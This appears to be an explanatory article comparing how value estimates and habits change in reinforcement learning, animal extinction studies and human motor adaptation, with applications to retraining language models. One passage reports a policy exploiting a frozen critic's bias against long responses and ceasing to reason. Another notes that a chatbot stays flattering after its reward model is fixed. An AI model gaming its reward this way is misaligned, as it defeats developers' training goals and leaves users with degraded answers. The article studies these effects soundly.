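# How quickly learned value estimates and learned habits change, and why the gap matters for retraining

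## Value estimates, policies and habits, and how old behaviour returns

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program changes how it acts according to the good or bad results of its earlier actions. Psychologists have studied this process in animals since the late nineteenth century, and since the 1990s neuroscientists and computer scientists have described it with much the same mathematics. Several of their theories distinguish a learned estimate of how good a situation or an action is from a learned tendency to act in a certain way.

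Value estimates and habits can change at different speeds, and a trainer can retrain one without retraining the other. The question is then what remains of the old learning. Therapists face this question when a phobia or drug habit returns after a treatment that seemed to work. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face it when they try to correct a model by changing the scores it learns from.

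### The basic terms

A woman buys coffee, her reward, at the same kiosk every morning. Her value estimate is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation (standing at the corner near the kiosk) or from an action (turning left there). One morning the coffee is burnt, and the shortfall against what she expected is a prediction error. In full, a prediction error is the reward received, plus any value now expected, minus the value expected before. The value now expected matters when she learns that a reward is coming before she receives it, as when she sees from across the street that the kiosk is open.

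Her policy is the part of her that chooses what to do, such as turning left at this corner at this hour. Computer scientists also call the policy the actor, and the part that holds the value estimates the critic. "Habit" is a narrower term for a learned response that a situation triggers and that does not adjust when its outcome loses value. Suppose the woman goes off coffee. If she still turns left to the kiosk, she has a habit, but if she walks straight on, the old turn came from a policy that took its purpose into account. Psychologists test rats the same way, by making a food unattractive and then watching whether the animals still press the lever that used to deliver it.

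In machine learning, fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data or rewards, much as a qualified cook learns a new restaurant's menu without relearning how to hold a knife. A reward model is a network that developers train on judgements of quality, such as choices between pairs of outputs, so that it can stand in for the original judge and score a language model's outputs during training.

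### Scoring, predicting and acting in a language model

Training a language model often involves a reward model, a critic and a policy, which are easy to mix up. Suppose the task is to explain a mortgage to a twelve-year-old. The policy is the language model itself, and it writes the explanation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The reward model gives the finished explanation a single score, say 7. At each token, the critic predicts what that score will be. If it predicted 5 and the score is 7, the error is 2, and training makes the policy more likely to write that sort of text again.

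*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward model and the critic as two different functions. The reward model maps a prompt x and a complete response y to a score R(x, y). The critic maps the prompt and the part of the response written so far to an estimate of the expected reward from that point on under the current policy. If the reward model scores only complete responses, this expected reward is the expected final score.

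The reward model learns its scores from human preferences. In the usual method, described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people pick the better of two responses, A and B. Training then adjusts the reward model so that σ(R(A) − R(B)) is high when people preferred A, where R is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so people don't have to rate responses on a consistent scale. Developers then train the language model against these scores with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. They may later collect new comparisons of the updated model's responses and use them to refine the reward model.

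*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that we need a critic as well as a reward model, because without a critic we cannot know whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. If the policy usually earns 12, a reward of 10 is below average, and training should make that response less likely. In PPO, the critic is an additional copy of the model that predicts a value for each token, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers can start both the critic and the reward model from a pretrained language model. This similarity probably accounts for some of the confusion between them.

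The reward model and the critic are alike only until training begins. Besta and colleagues describe the reward model as frozen, which gives the policy a fixed target. The critic keeps learning after every batch of responses, because its predictions are about the current policy, which keeps changing. Both networks are called evaluators, but a reward model is wrong when its scores differ from what people want, whereas a critic can be wrong merely because the policy has changed since the critic was last updated.

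Retraining the reward model changes what counts as good, and further training can then bring the critic and the policy into line with it. Retraining the critic changes only its predictions, and if the old reward model is still in place, further training will move them back towards the old scores.

Many recent systems have no critic. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and training compares each with the rest of its group. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, attribute the move away from critics to complaints that they take too many resources to train and give unreliable estimates. They also show that a critic can serve as a reward model, so the two terms describe a network's role in a particular training run. They took a critic from an ordinary training run on mathematics problems, froze it, and used its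 predictions as the reward. Once they had corrected its scores for length and reduced them to pass or fail, the policy did as well as one that learned from checked answers. With the raw scores, the policy exploited the critic's bias against long responses and stopped reasoning.

After a chatbot is released, normally only its policy runs. Developers discard the critic when training ends, as Li and colleagues point out, and the reward model plays no part in writing replies, though some systems keep a scorer to choose among several drafts. If a company finds that its reward model favoured flattery and repairs it, the released chatbot will remain just as flattering until someone retrains the policy, because the policy has already learned to flatter. A rat, by contrast, keeps its value estimates, and they may continue to influence its behaviour, so any parallel between the rat and the chatbot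 needs testing case by case.

### The simplest actor-critic rules

How a value estimate and a policy can come apart is easiest to see in the smallest possible learner. Imagine one situation and two actions: a rat in a box can press a lever or do something else, such as groom. V is the critic's estimate of the reward to be had in the box, whatever the rat does. Each action also has a preference m, a number that means something only in comparison with the other action's number. *The Actor-Critic Model*, an interactive teaching page, gives the rules that apply after each choice:

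d = r − V

V ← V + a_c × d

m(action taken) ← m(action taken) + a_p × d

The prediction error d is just the reward r minus V, since nothing follows the reward and there is no further value to add. The critic's learning rate, a_c, sets how far V moves towards the latest reward. The policy's learning rate, a_p, sets how far the preference for the chosen action moves. The preference for the other action stays where it was. A formula called the softmax then turns the preferences into probabilities:

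P(lever) = e^m(lever) / (e^m(lever) + e^m(other))

The full version also includes a temperature, which sets how random the choices are and is 1 here. How often the rat presses then depends only on the gap between the two preferences. It presses half the time when the gap is 0, about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when the gap is 3.

These rules use the same error, d, to update both the critic's value estimates and the policy's preferences, so the preferences can change only while the critic's predictions are wrong. Once V has caught up with the reward, d is zero and the policy stops changing, whether or not it is a good policy.

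The critic often catches up quickly because engineers tend to give it a higher learning rate than the policy, for stability reasons that come from the theory of these algorithms. In the standard PPO runs of Li and colleagues, the critic's learning rate was 0.00001, ten times the policy's 0.000001. Step sizes in a large network do not translate directly into the rates of a two-action learner, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide to how much faster a critic changes.

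### A value estimate that reaches zero first

The following example is the author's own calculation from the rules above, not an experiment. A rat has had long training with a lever that gives a reward of 1 every time. V has settled at 1, and the lever's preference exceeds the alternative's by 3, so the rat chooses the lever 95.3% of the time. The critic's learning rate is a_c = 0.25 and the policy's is a_p = 0.05. Then all reward stops.

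On the first unrewarded press the error is 0 − 1 = −1. V drops by a quarter, to 0.75, and the lever's preference drops by 0.05. On the next press the error is only −0.75, then −0.5625, and so on. If the rat presses every time, the figures run like this:

| Unrewarded presses so far | V | Lever's lead in preference | Chance of choosing the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.95 | 95.0% |
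| 5 | 0.24 | 2.85 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 2.81 | 94.3% |
| 20 | 0.00 | 2.80 | 94.3% |

The errors form a shrinking series that sums to −V/a_c, or −1/0.25 = −4. The lever's preference changes by a_p times that sum, so over an endless run of unrewarded presses it falls by a total of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The lever's lead over grooming can shrink by at most this amount, because whenever the rat grooms while V is still above zero, the negative error lowers the preference for grooming and widens the lead slightly.

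After 20 unrewarded presses the learning signal has gone, and another thousand would have no measurable effect. The rat would seem to have unlearned the lever if we looked only at its value estimate, but its behaviour has barely changed since the day before.

The outcome depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, since the largest possible loss of preference is V × a_p/a_c. A slow critic keeps producing negative errors for long enough to change the policy. If the rates were swapped, so that the policy learned at 0.25 and the critic at 0.05, the errors would sum to −20, and the lever could lose up to 5 units of preference, more than its whole lead.

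Rewarding an alternative can also weaken the preference for the lever. The rat in the example still grooms on about one trial in seventeen. If grooming now brings a reward, the error on that trial is positive, which raises both the preference for grooming and V. The next unrewarded press then yields less than the new V, so the error is negative and the preference for pressing falls. Retraining with a rewarded alternative therefore restores the negative error that fades when reward is only withdrawn.

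Small changes to the learning rules also affect how quickly a preference changes. The actor-critic model in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a study of mice, multiplies each change in the policy by 1 − P, where P is the probability of the action taken, so the preference for a near-certain choice hardly changes. With that factor, four units of error on the lever would cut its lead by about 0.01, compared with 0.2 under the simpler rule. But the model also makes the preference fade slightly on every trial, with or without an error, which would return the rat to indifference after enough trials.

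### What the example leaves out

Animals stop pressing when the food stops, but the current two-action learner does not, so something else must suppress the response in animals. One candidate is simple fading. Another is that a low value estimate directly makes the animal less inclined to do anything in that box. A third is that the animal learns something new, namely to hold back.

The kind of persistence in the example does occur for a time. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that had learned to expect a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same moment, gave the animals a way to escape over a barrier. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping for many more trials, but by trial 270 they were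 staying put past the time when the shock used to come. The avoidance faded even though avoidance has a special reason to last, which is that an animal that always leaves early never finds out that the danger has passed.

The assumption of a single error may also be too simple. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, while mice listened to tones and chose a left or right port for a reward. In the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it reflected how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, given the sound, and unusually large or small rewards did not significantly change it. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there as the mice made their choice,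 the mice became biased towards repeating that choice.

Greenstreet and colleagues propose that a signal of this kind builds habits through repetition alone. In their simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its own random choices. Adding the signal to an ordinary actor and critic sped up learning. If such a system controlled lever pressing, the disappearance of the reward error would not weaken the pressing, and each further press would help maintain it. The proposal helps explain why habits persist, but it makes their extinction harder to explain.

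An older family of models makes the opposite error. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of how animals link a signal to its outcome, represents the strength of that link as a single number, which shrinks when the outcome fails to arrive. The model therefore predicts that withdrawing the outcome undoes the original learning. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports that this prediction is widely accepted to be wrong. Animals do stop responding, contrary to the first model's prediction that the response lasts for ever, but under the right conditions they start again.

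### Extinction and the ways back

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its reward stops, and also the procedure that produces the decline. Researchers also use the word for learned fear, which they study by pairing a tone with a shock, then playing the tone alone until the animal no longer reacts to it. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, argues that extinction adds a second piece of learning and leaves the first in place, so the tone has two meanings. He compares the tone to the word "Fire!", which gets one reaction in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The context, which can be a room, a drug state or a stretch of time, determines which meaning applies.

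An extinguished response can return in four ways:

- Spontaneous recovery is its return after time has passed. In Bouton's laboratory, responding on the first trial after a delay could be as strong as at the end of the original training.
- Renewal is its return after a change of context, most readily when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned. In one experiment that Bouton describes, animals had 8 conditioning trials and then 84 extinction trials. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of those, and still showed it again when the context changed back.
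- Reinstatement is its return after the animal meets the reward, or its cue, again. The same thing happens with fear, where a few shocks on their own can revive the reaction to the tone a day later.
- Resurgence is its return when a newer, alternative response stops paying. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, extend the definition to any worsening of the terms on which the alternative pays.

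Savings, the faster relearning of a behaviour that had seemed to be gone, are a subtler sign that some of the original learning has survived. Rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal, and then stopped after extinction, relearned the response significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, count renewal and rapid relearning among the main drivers of relapse in people who have given up a drug.

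Whether an old behaviour can return without being relearned depends on whether it was suppressed or erased. Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing, while erasure removes what the learner had acquired to produce it. A latent behaviour is one that no longer appears but the system can still produce without relearning it. The term applies equally well to animals and neural networks because it doesn't depend on how either stores the behaviour.

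It is easier to show that an old response was suppressed than that it was erased. If the response returns without new training, some of the old learning must have survived, but its absence may only mean that the experimenter hasn't found the right trigger. Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. Bouton cites experiments on fear and taste aversion in which animals relearned an extinguished response more slowly than they had first learned it, and in some of these there was separate evidence that the old learning was intact. He attributes the slow relearning to the animals still retrieving what they had learned in extinction, which suppressed the old response.

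Extinction may truly erase learning in the sea slug *Hermissenda*. Slugs that have experienced light together with rotation become slower to move towards light, and extinction reverses this. *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda* found no spontaneous recovery at 48 or 72 hours and no reinstatement, and concluded that the memory was no longer present, at least in its original form. The study did not test for renewal, however, because it was unclear whether slugs tie this kind of learning to a context.

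Reconsolidation is the restabilising of a memory after recall has made it temporarily open to change. A treatment given during that interval might alter the old memory itself. The amount of exposure partly determines whether reconsolidation or extinction occurs. According to *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, a brief reminder tends to set off reconsolidation, while long or repeated exposure to the signal produces extinction.

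Neural networks have one practical advantage over slugs and rats in tests for surviving memories. Each test is an experience that may change an animal before the next test, but researchers can copy a network as often as they like and try each possible trigger on a fresh copy.

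## Fast and slow learning in human reaching and in monkeys' gaze

To find hidden traces of old learning in people, experimenters have to return a behaviour to its starting point, remove whatever drives further learning, and keep measuring. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* (Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr, 2006) used this method with 14 volunteers and a robot arm.

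Each volunteer held the arm's handle and made quick reaches between two targets 10 centimetres apart. After some practice with the motors off, the robot began to push the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. Over roughly 130 reaches, people learned to push back and keep the hand's path nearly straight. The robot then pushed the opposite way for 15 reaches, enough to cancel the visible effect of the earlier training. In the last phase, it used two stiff virtual walls to keep the hand within 0.6 millimetres of a straight line. People therefore made almost no errors to learn from, but the robot still recorded how hard they pressed against the walls.

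On the first few reaches between the walls, people either didn't push sideways or pushed slightly in the direction they had learned last, so the original training seemed to be gone. Within 10 to 20 reaches they were again pushing against the first force, although the robot no longer exerted it, and by about the 90th reach this push had mostly faded. Half the volunteers had experienced the two forces in the opposite order, and their pushes returned in the opposite direction, so a general drift to one side can't explain the result.

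Researchers who study movement call this spontaneous recovery, though it differs from the recovery of an extinguished response in a rat. The volunteers had trained on an opposite force, whereas a rat in extinction only stops getting food. The volunteers' old response also came back within minutes. This recovery may not depend on the passing of time. Smith and colleagues cite earlier studies in which short-term movement memories changed little during waits of up to an hour, but decayed when people or animals kept moving without feedback about their errors.

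### Two processes that share one error

Smith and colleagues explain the rebound with two learning processes that add up to a single push. Both learn from the same error, at different speeds, and both forget a little on every trial. Let f be the robot's force, which is 1 for the first force and −1 for the opposite one, and let x be the push that the person has learned, so that x = 1 would cancel the first force completely. On each trial:

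e = f − x, where x = slow + fast

slow ← 0.992 × slow + 0.02 × e

fast ← 0.59 × fast + 0.21 × e

The first number in each rule, A, is the share of the old learning that survives to the next trial. The second, B, is the share of the error that the process learns from. The fast process learns about ten times as much from an error as the slow one, but it loses 41% of what it has learned on every trial, while the slow process loses less than 1%. These values fit the volunteers' data best, though A for the fast process could plausibly lie between 0.43 and 0.76.

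The rest of this example is the author's own calculation from the two rules. In long training with the first force, each process settles where its learning on a trial replaces its forgetting. For the slow process, 0.008 × slow = 0.02 × e, so slow = 2.5e. For the fast one, 0.41 × fast = 0.21 × e, so fast = 0.51e. Since e is the part of the force that the push doesn't cancel, e = 1 − (2.5e + 0.51e), which gives about 0.25. The slow process then settles at about 0.62 and the fast one at about 0.13, for a total push of 0.75. The push never reaches 1 because both processes keep forgetting.

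When the force reverses, the first error is −1 − 0.75 = −1.75. In one trial, the fast process moves from 0.13 to −0.29, while the slow one drops only from 0.62 to 0.58. After four reversed trials, the slow process is at 0.50 and the fast one at −0.51, so the push is almost zero. If the error is then held at zero, both processes can only decay. Ten trials later, the slow process keeps 92% of its 0.50 and the fast one keeps less than 1% of its −0.51, so the push returns to 0.46 without new training.

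The volunteers' rebound was smaller than that. One reason is that they had 15 reversed trials, and the same calculation then predicts a rebound of about 0.24. The length of the retraining makes a great difference in this model:

| Reversed trials | Slow | Fast | Push at the end of retraining | Push after ten error-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
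| 4 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.27 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

A trainer who watched only the push would stop after four trials, when the slow process still held four-fifths of the old learning. The slow process takes about 32 trials to lose all of it, and by then the visible behaviour has gone well past neutral and become a habit of pushing the other way. The fast process soon masks the old learning (suppression) while the slow process gradually loses it (erasure), but the push alone doesn't show how far either has progressed.

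The same model produces savings. Suppose the first force returns after the four reversed trials, when the push is at zero. A beginner also starts from zero, and learns a push of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.36 after one, two and three trials. The retrained learner reaches 0.43, 0.59 and 0.65, because the slow process still has most of its adaptation to the first force and the fast process only has to stop offsetting it. The beginner needs more than 40 trials to reach the 0.59 that the retrained learner reaches in two.

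A model with one process can't reproduce any of this. If its single number is zero, it is in the same state as a beginner, so it will behave like one. Smith and colleagues also tested an older proposal with two processes, one for increasing a movement and one for decreasing it. It predicted savings, but its standard form wrongly predicted that the push would stay at zero between the walls.

The model does not specify how the two processes connect. Both may learn directly from the error, or only the fast process may, with the slow process then learning gradually from the fast one. Smith and colleagues show that the two arrangements can produce identical behaviour, so watching healthy people reach could not tell them apart.

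### Recognising an old situation

A rival account explains the rebound without assuming that fast learning wears off. Someone who lifts a milk carton and finds it lighter than expected concludes that it is nearly empty and uses what they already know about nearly empty cartons, rather than gradually relearning what milk weighs. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, argue that people treat a robot's pushes the same way. Their model, COIN (for "contextual inference"), keeps a separate memory for each context a person has met, such as no force, a push to the left and a push to the right.

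Before each movement, the model estimates the probability of each context and averages the memories, weighted by those probabilities. After the movement, it uses the outcome to revise the probabilities and updates each memory in proportion to the probability that its context was in force. If none of the old contexts fits, it creates a new memory.

Behaviour can therefore change either because the memories change, which Heald and colleagues call proper learning, or because the probabilities of the contexts change, which they call apparent learning. For example, suppose the memory for one context specifies a push of 0.7 and the memory for another specifies none. If the probability of the first context rises from 10% to 60%, the push rises from 0.07 to 0.42, although neither memory has changed.

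On this account, the volunteers kept their memory of the first force while forming a second memory for the opposite one, which they briefly came to expect. Between the walls they got little evidence about which force was present because, as *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* points out, error-free trials make it hard to work out the context precisely. They had met the first force on far more trials, so it soon seemed the most likely again and they started to push against it. Savings have a similar explanation, because people who have met a force before give it a higher probability when it returns.

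The idea is close to Bouton's account of extinction, in which a tone acquires a second meaning and the context determines which one applies. If Smith and colleagues' two-rate model is right, longer retraining steadily removes the old learning, whereas if Heald and colleagues are right, much of the retraining goes into a new memory, and the old one can survive as long as the learner attributes the new experience to a different context.

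### Results that separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict the rebound, so Heald and colleagues looked for a case where the predictions differ. Sixteen people learned one force over 125 trials, then the opposite force over 15, and then moved between virtual walls for 150 trials. For half of them, the robot brought back the original force on the third and fourth of these 150 trials, so those two trials were not error-free.

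In the two-rate model, two such reminders mostly affect the fast process. With the values from Smith and colleagues, they raise the push to about 0.48, but it falls to 0.29 over the next five error-free trials, only about 0.05 more than without the reminders. If people infer contexts, two trials with the old force are strong evidence that it is back, so the old memory should return strongly and fade slowly. The volunteers' recovery was strong and lasted to the end of the experiment, as expected if people infer contexts, and it resembles reinstatement in animals.

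COIN also fitted the measurements better than the two-rate model for six of the eight people in each group, on a score that penalises extra adjustable numbers (COIN has seven and the two-rate model five). The groups were small, and COIN did not fit better for four of the sixteen people, but the course of the recovery after the reminders is stronger evidence against the two-rate model than these scores.

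The two-rate model also has trouble explaining savings, the faster relearning of something learned before. In the model, savings depend on what is left in the slow process, and about 100 trials with no force would cut that from 0.50 to 0.06. Yet Heald and colleagues describe faster relearning even after the first learning has been washed out. Explaining other experiments takes more than two processes. In *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, Forano and Franklin (2020) had twenty people learn two opposite forces at the same time, with the side of the screen showing which to expect. Both responses rebounded after retraining, which should not happen if all tasks share a single fast process. The best overall account had a separate fast process for each force and a third, "ultraslow" rate of learning, since what remained of the old responses hardly decayed over several hundred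 error-free trials.

Eye movements complicate the two-process account further. Orozco, Albert and Shadmehr (2021), in *Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades*, moved a target while people's eyes were already jumping towards it, so that the eyes always landed in the wrong place. The commands that slowed the eye down adapted quickly but lost some of that adaptation during 30-second breaks, while the commands that sped it up adapted slowly and lost none. These looked like the fast and slow processes operating within a single movement. But when the researchers reversed the error and then removed it, both sets of commands recovered about 21% of what they had first learned. According to the standard model, recovery should have come from the difference between them, so Orozco and colleagues had to add a third process that both parts of the movement shared.

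The two accounts may describe different parts of the motor system. That is the conclusion of Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, who studied reaches in which a cursor on a screen veered 30 degrees away from the direction of the hand. They separated two kinds of unconscious learning:

- Implicit aiming is an unnoticed change in where a person chooses to reach. To isolate it, the researchers showed the cursor a second and a half after each movement, a delay that all but abolishes automatic correction, and gave people too little time to plan a deliberate strategy.
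- Implicit recalibration is the automatic correction of a movement after it has missed. To isolate it, the researchers showed the cursor at once, always 30 degrees off whatever the hand did, and told people to ignore it.

After washout, the aiming group learned faster in a second round of training than in the first, while the recalibration group learned more slowly. Aiming dropped by 35% after the first one-minute break and by about 15% after later ones, as expected if people become surer of the context with practice. Recalibration dropped by about 4 degrees after every break, which is consistent with a memory that simply decays with time.

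COIN reproduced the pattern for aiming. A model of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to correct movements, reproduced the pattern for recalibration. One layer of this model learns and forgets quickly, while another learns slowly and retains what it learns. The model also has cells that respond most to opposite errors, and activity left over from the washout hinders relearning. It therefore learns at two speeds, like the 2006 model, but does not show savings. The comparison is uneven, because COIN cannot make sensible predictions about a cursor that moves independently of the hand. Only the cerebellar model was tested on both sets of data, and it did not reproduce the pattern for aiming.

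### Flexible and stable values in the monkey's caudate

People in these experiments learned to correct their movements, not to judge what is worth having. The error was a distance or a force, and both processes in Smith and colleagues' model are parts of a movement command. Evidence on fast and slow learning of values comes from monkeys that learned which pictures led to reward.

The caudate nucleus is a long, curved part of the striatum, deep in the brain. In *Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail*, Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka (2014) recorded single neurons in the caudate's front end, the head, and its rear end, the tail. They trained monkeys on abstract patterns in two ways.

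In the flexible task, a monkey saw one of two patterns and had to look at it. Looking at one brought a drink and looking at the other brought nothing, and the two swapped without warning after every 30 to 40 trials. In the stable task, the patterns came in sets of eight, and four of them always brought a drink. The monkey practised each set on more than four days, with 20 trials per pattern in a session. At least a day after the last session, the researchers showed the patterns again while the monkey stared at a dot. The drinks it received then did not depend on the patterns.

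Visually responsive neurons in the head followed the reversals, typically firing more strongly for whichever pattern currently brought reward and hardly responding to the patterns with long-standing values. A typical tail neuron responded differently to the two reversing patterns, but its response to each stayed the same when their values swapped. It fired more strongly for patterns that had consistently brought reward over days.

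Earlier work with one of the same monkeys showed that both regions affect behaviour. Temporarily silencing the head made the monkey worse at looking towards whichever pattern was currently rewarded, and silencing the tail removed the monkey's automatic preference for patterns rewarded in the past. In *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail*, Amita, Kim and colleagues (2020) instead used light to activate the tail's output, which made it easier for the monkeys to shift their gaze.

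The tail's memory is large. By the end of the 2014 study, the three monkeys had learned stable values for 272, 456 and 608 patterns. Ghazizadeh, Griggs and Hikosaka (2016), in *Ecological Origins of Object Salience*, trained four other monkeys on about 300 patterns each, over more than five days per pattern. On later days the monkeys could look wherever they liked, and looking at a pattern earned them nothing. From the first glance, they looked more often at patterns that had brought large rewards.

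According to Kim's (2021) review, *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory*, these memories last from several days to more than a year. People show the same bias. After volunteers spent four days learning that certain patterns earned money, their eyes drifted to those patterns even when nothing was at stake, and still did so over a month later. They said they had not intended to look for anything.

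These results show that an animal can update one set of value estimates within minutes while another set stays the same, but not what happens when the two conflict. The 2014 study used different objects for the reversing and stable values, so no monkey had to unlearn the value of a pattern that had been rewarded for weeks. A test of retraining would stop rewarding such a pattern and track both regions until the monkey's gaze changed.

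### Why one store forgets and the other does not

The head and tail might learn at different speeds because they respond differently to the same dopamine signal, or because they receive different signals. Kim and colleagues traced the dopamine neurons that supply each region. In one monkey they found 1,059 that reached the head, 455 that reached the tail, and only nine that reached both. This separation would allow the two regions to receive different signals, but it doesn't prove that they do. Later recordings gave some support to the idea that the signals differ. Dopamine neurons of the kind that supply the tail did not respond to an unexpected reward, whereas a standard prediction error signal would. The mouse study by Greenstreet and colleagues also found a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum that tracked unexpected movements and not rewards.

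Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, propose a model in which the main difference between the regions is forgetting. Each region holds value estimates that it updates in the usual way. The estimates may then also decay at every step in time, whether or not anything happens to contradict them:

V ← V + a × d

V ← (1 − κ) × V

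Here d is the prediction error, a is the learning rate and κ is the rate of decay. The circuit for the head learns quickly and its values decay, with a = 0.25 and κ = 0.01. The circuit for the tail learns at a tenth of that speed, with a = 0.025 and no decay. It never receives the reward, and learns instead from an equal mix of the head circuit's value for the next moment and its own value for that moment. This resembles the second version of the two-rate model, in which the slow process learns from the fast one.

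Kato and Morita trained the model for 200 trials of five steps each, followed by a rest period of another 1,000 steps, and then presented the old signal without any reward. At 1% decay per step, less than a ten-thousandth of the original value remained after the rest period, so the head circuit no longer responded to the signal. The tail circuit still did, as in the monkeys.

In the first version of the model, each unrewarded trial then gave the tail circuit a large negative error, and its memory had almost gone after 200 trials, whereas the monkeys' dopamine neurons kept their response. Halving the weight of the circuit's own current value in the error calculation made the memory last much longer. Kato and Morita suggest that this helps to form stable habits and may carry a risk of addiction. But they made this adjustment to match the recordings, and they know of no direct demonstration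 that the connections that store values in the striatum decay as the model requires.

The model has no separate critic and actor, a stated limitation. If it had an actor like the one in the lever-pressing example, the old preference could weaken only while the critic still predicted a reward. If the value estimate had already decayed to zero during a rest, the first unrewarded press would produce no error and leave the preference unchanged. Forgetting in the critic would thus protect the old policy from extinction. In an animal with both fast and slow stores, the slow one might still predict some reward, so an unrewarded press would produce the negative error needed to weaken the preference. No one has tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that forgetting a value is harmless.

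### Neither pair is a value estimate and a habit

In reaching, the fast and slow processes both contribute to the same movement, and neither predicts a reward. In monkeys, the fast and slow regions both hold value estimates. In the lever-pressing example, the fast process corresponded to a critic and the slow one to a habit, but neither of these cases supports that division.

The monkeys' gaze looks habitual because it persists when looking brings no reward, and Kim calls it a visual habit. It is unknown whether it is a habit in the strict sense, because none of the studies described here first made the reward unattractive, for instance by letting the monkeys drink their fill of juice before showing them the patterns. Even if the gaze persisted after that, the activity of the tail neurons would still show that a stored value guides it. Experiments on rats have begun to address whether habits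 in general contain values.

How fast something changes is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a value estimate or a policy. An old behaviour may survive retraining because the policy has not caught up with the critic, but it may equally survive because the retraining never reached a second set of value estimates. Distinguishing these explanations in the monkeys required recording from both ends of the caudate and silencing each in turn, since behaviour alone would not have shown which was right.

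## Rats at an empty goal: changing the value without running the habit

Researchers can test whether a habit contains a value by changing the value while preventing the animal from performing the habit. Psychologists have done this with rats since the 1940s. In latent extinction, they train a rat to run through a maze for food, then carry it to the goal and shut it in with the empty dish. The rat learns, without making the run, that the goal no longer has food. Later they put it back at the start and watch whether it still sets off for the goal.

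After being shut in at the empty goal, rats often run more slowly or go elsewhere. Goodman and Packard (2019) recount in *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* that this result counted against the psychologist Clark Hull's view that a response weakens only when the animal makes it and gets nothing. It fit the view of his rival Edward Tolman, who thought that animals learn what to expect in each place. Shutting the rat in a box in another room, or elsewhere in the same room, does not have the same effect, so the rat must be learning about the goal itself.

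Latent extinction is the closest that animal experiments come to updating a critic while the behaviour model stays frozen. Psychologists can't read the rat's new value estimate directly, as engineers can with a critic, so they have to infer it from what the rat does next.

### Going to a place and turning left

A rat that runs down a straight alley may be heading for a place or repeating a movement, and the two look the same. Goodman and Packard (2015) distinguished them with a plus-shaped maze in *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction Protocols*. The rats started from the north arm on some trials and from the south arm on others. For 21 rats, the food was always in the east arm, so they had to reach the same place by different turns. For the other 25, a left turn always led to the food, which was in the east arm on trials from the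 north and in the west arm on trials from the south.

Each rat had 102 training trials over eight days, with half a piece of breakfast cereal as the reward. Three days of extinction followed. In ordinary extinction, rats made ten runs a day to an empty dish. In latent extinction, rats spent ten one-minute periods a day shut in the end of an arm where they used to find food. The rats trained to turn left had these periods split between two arms, so Goodman and Packard gave another group twenty periods a day, ten in each arm. Control rats stayed out of the maze.

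A day later, every rat had four test runs without food. The experimenter did not know which treatment each rat had received. He or she counted the runs on which the rat went directly to the old food site and timed how long the rat took to get there, up to 120 seconds.

| What the rat had learned | Extinction | Rats | Direct runs out of 4 | Average seconds to the old food site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
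| Go to a place | None | 7 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Go to a place | Latent | 7 | 2.4 | 41 |
| Go to a place | Ordinary | 7 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Turn left | None | 7 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Turn left | Latent, 10 periods a day | 6 | 3.0 | 17 |
| Turn left | Latent, 20 periods a day | 6 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Turn left | Ordinary | 6 | 1.3 | 93 |

Latent extinction worked for the rats that had learned a place. They made about one fewer direct run than the controls and took more than three times as long. A rat choosing arms at random would average at most two direct runs, so these rats had lost most of their preference for the east arm, though they did not avoid it. For the rats that had learned to turn left, an hour in the empty arms over three days made no significant difference, although ordinary extinction worked in both tasks.

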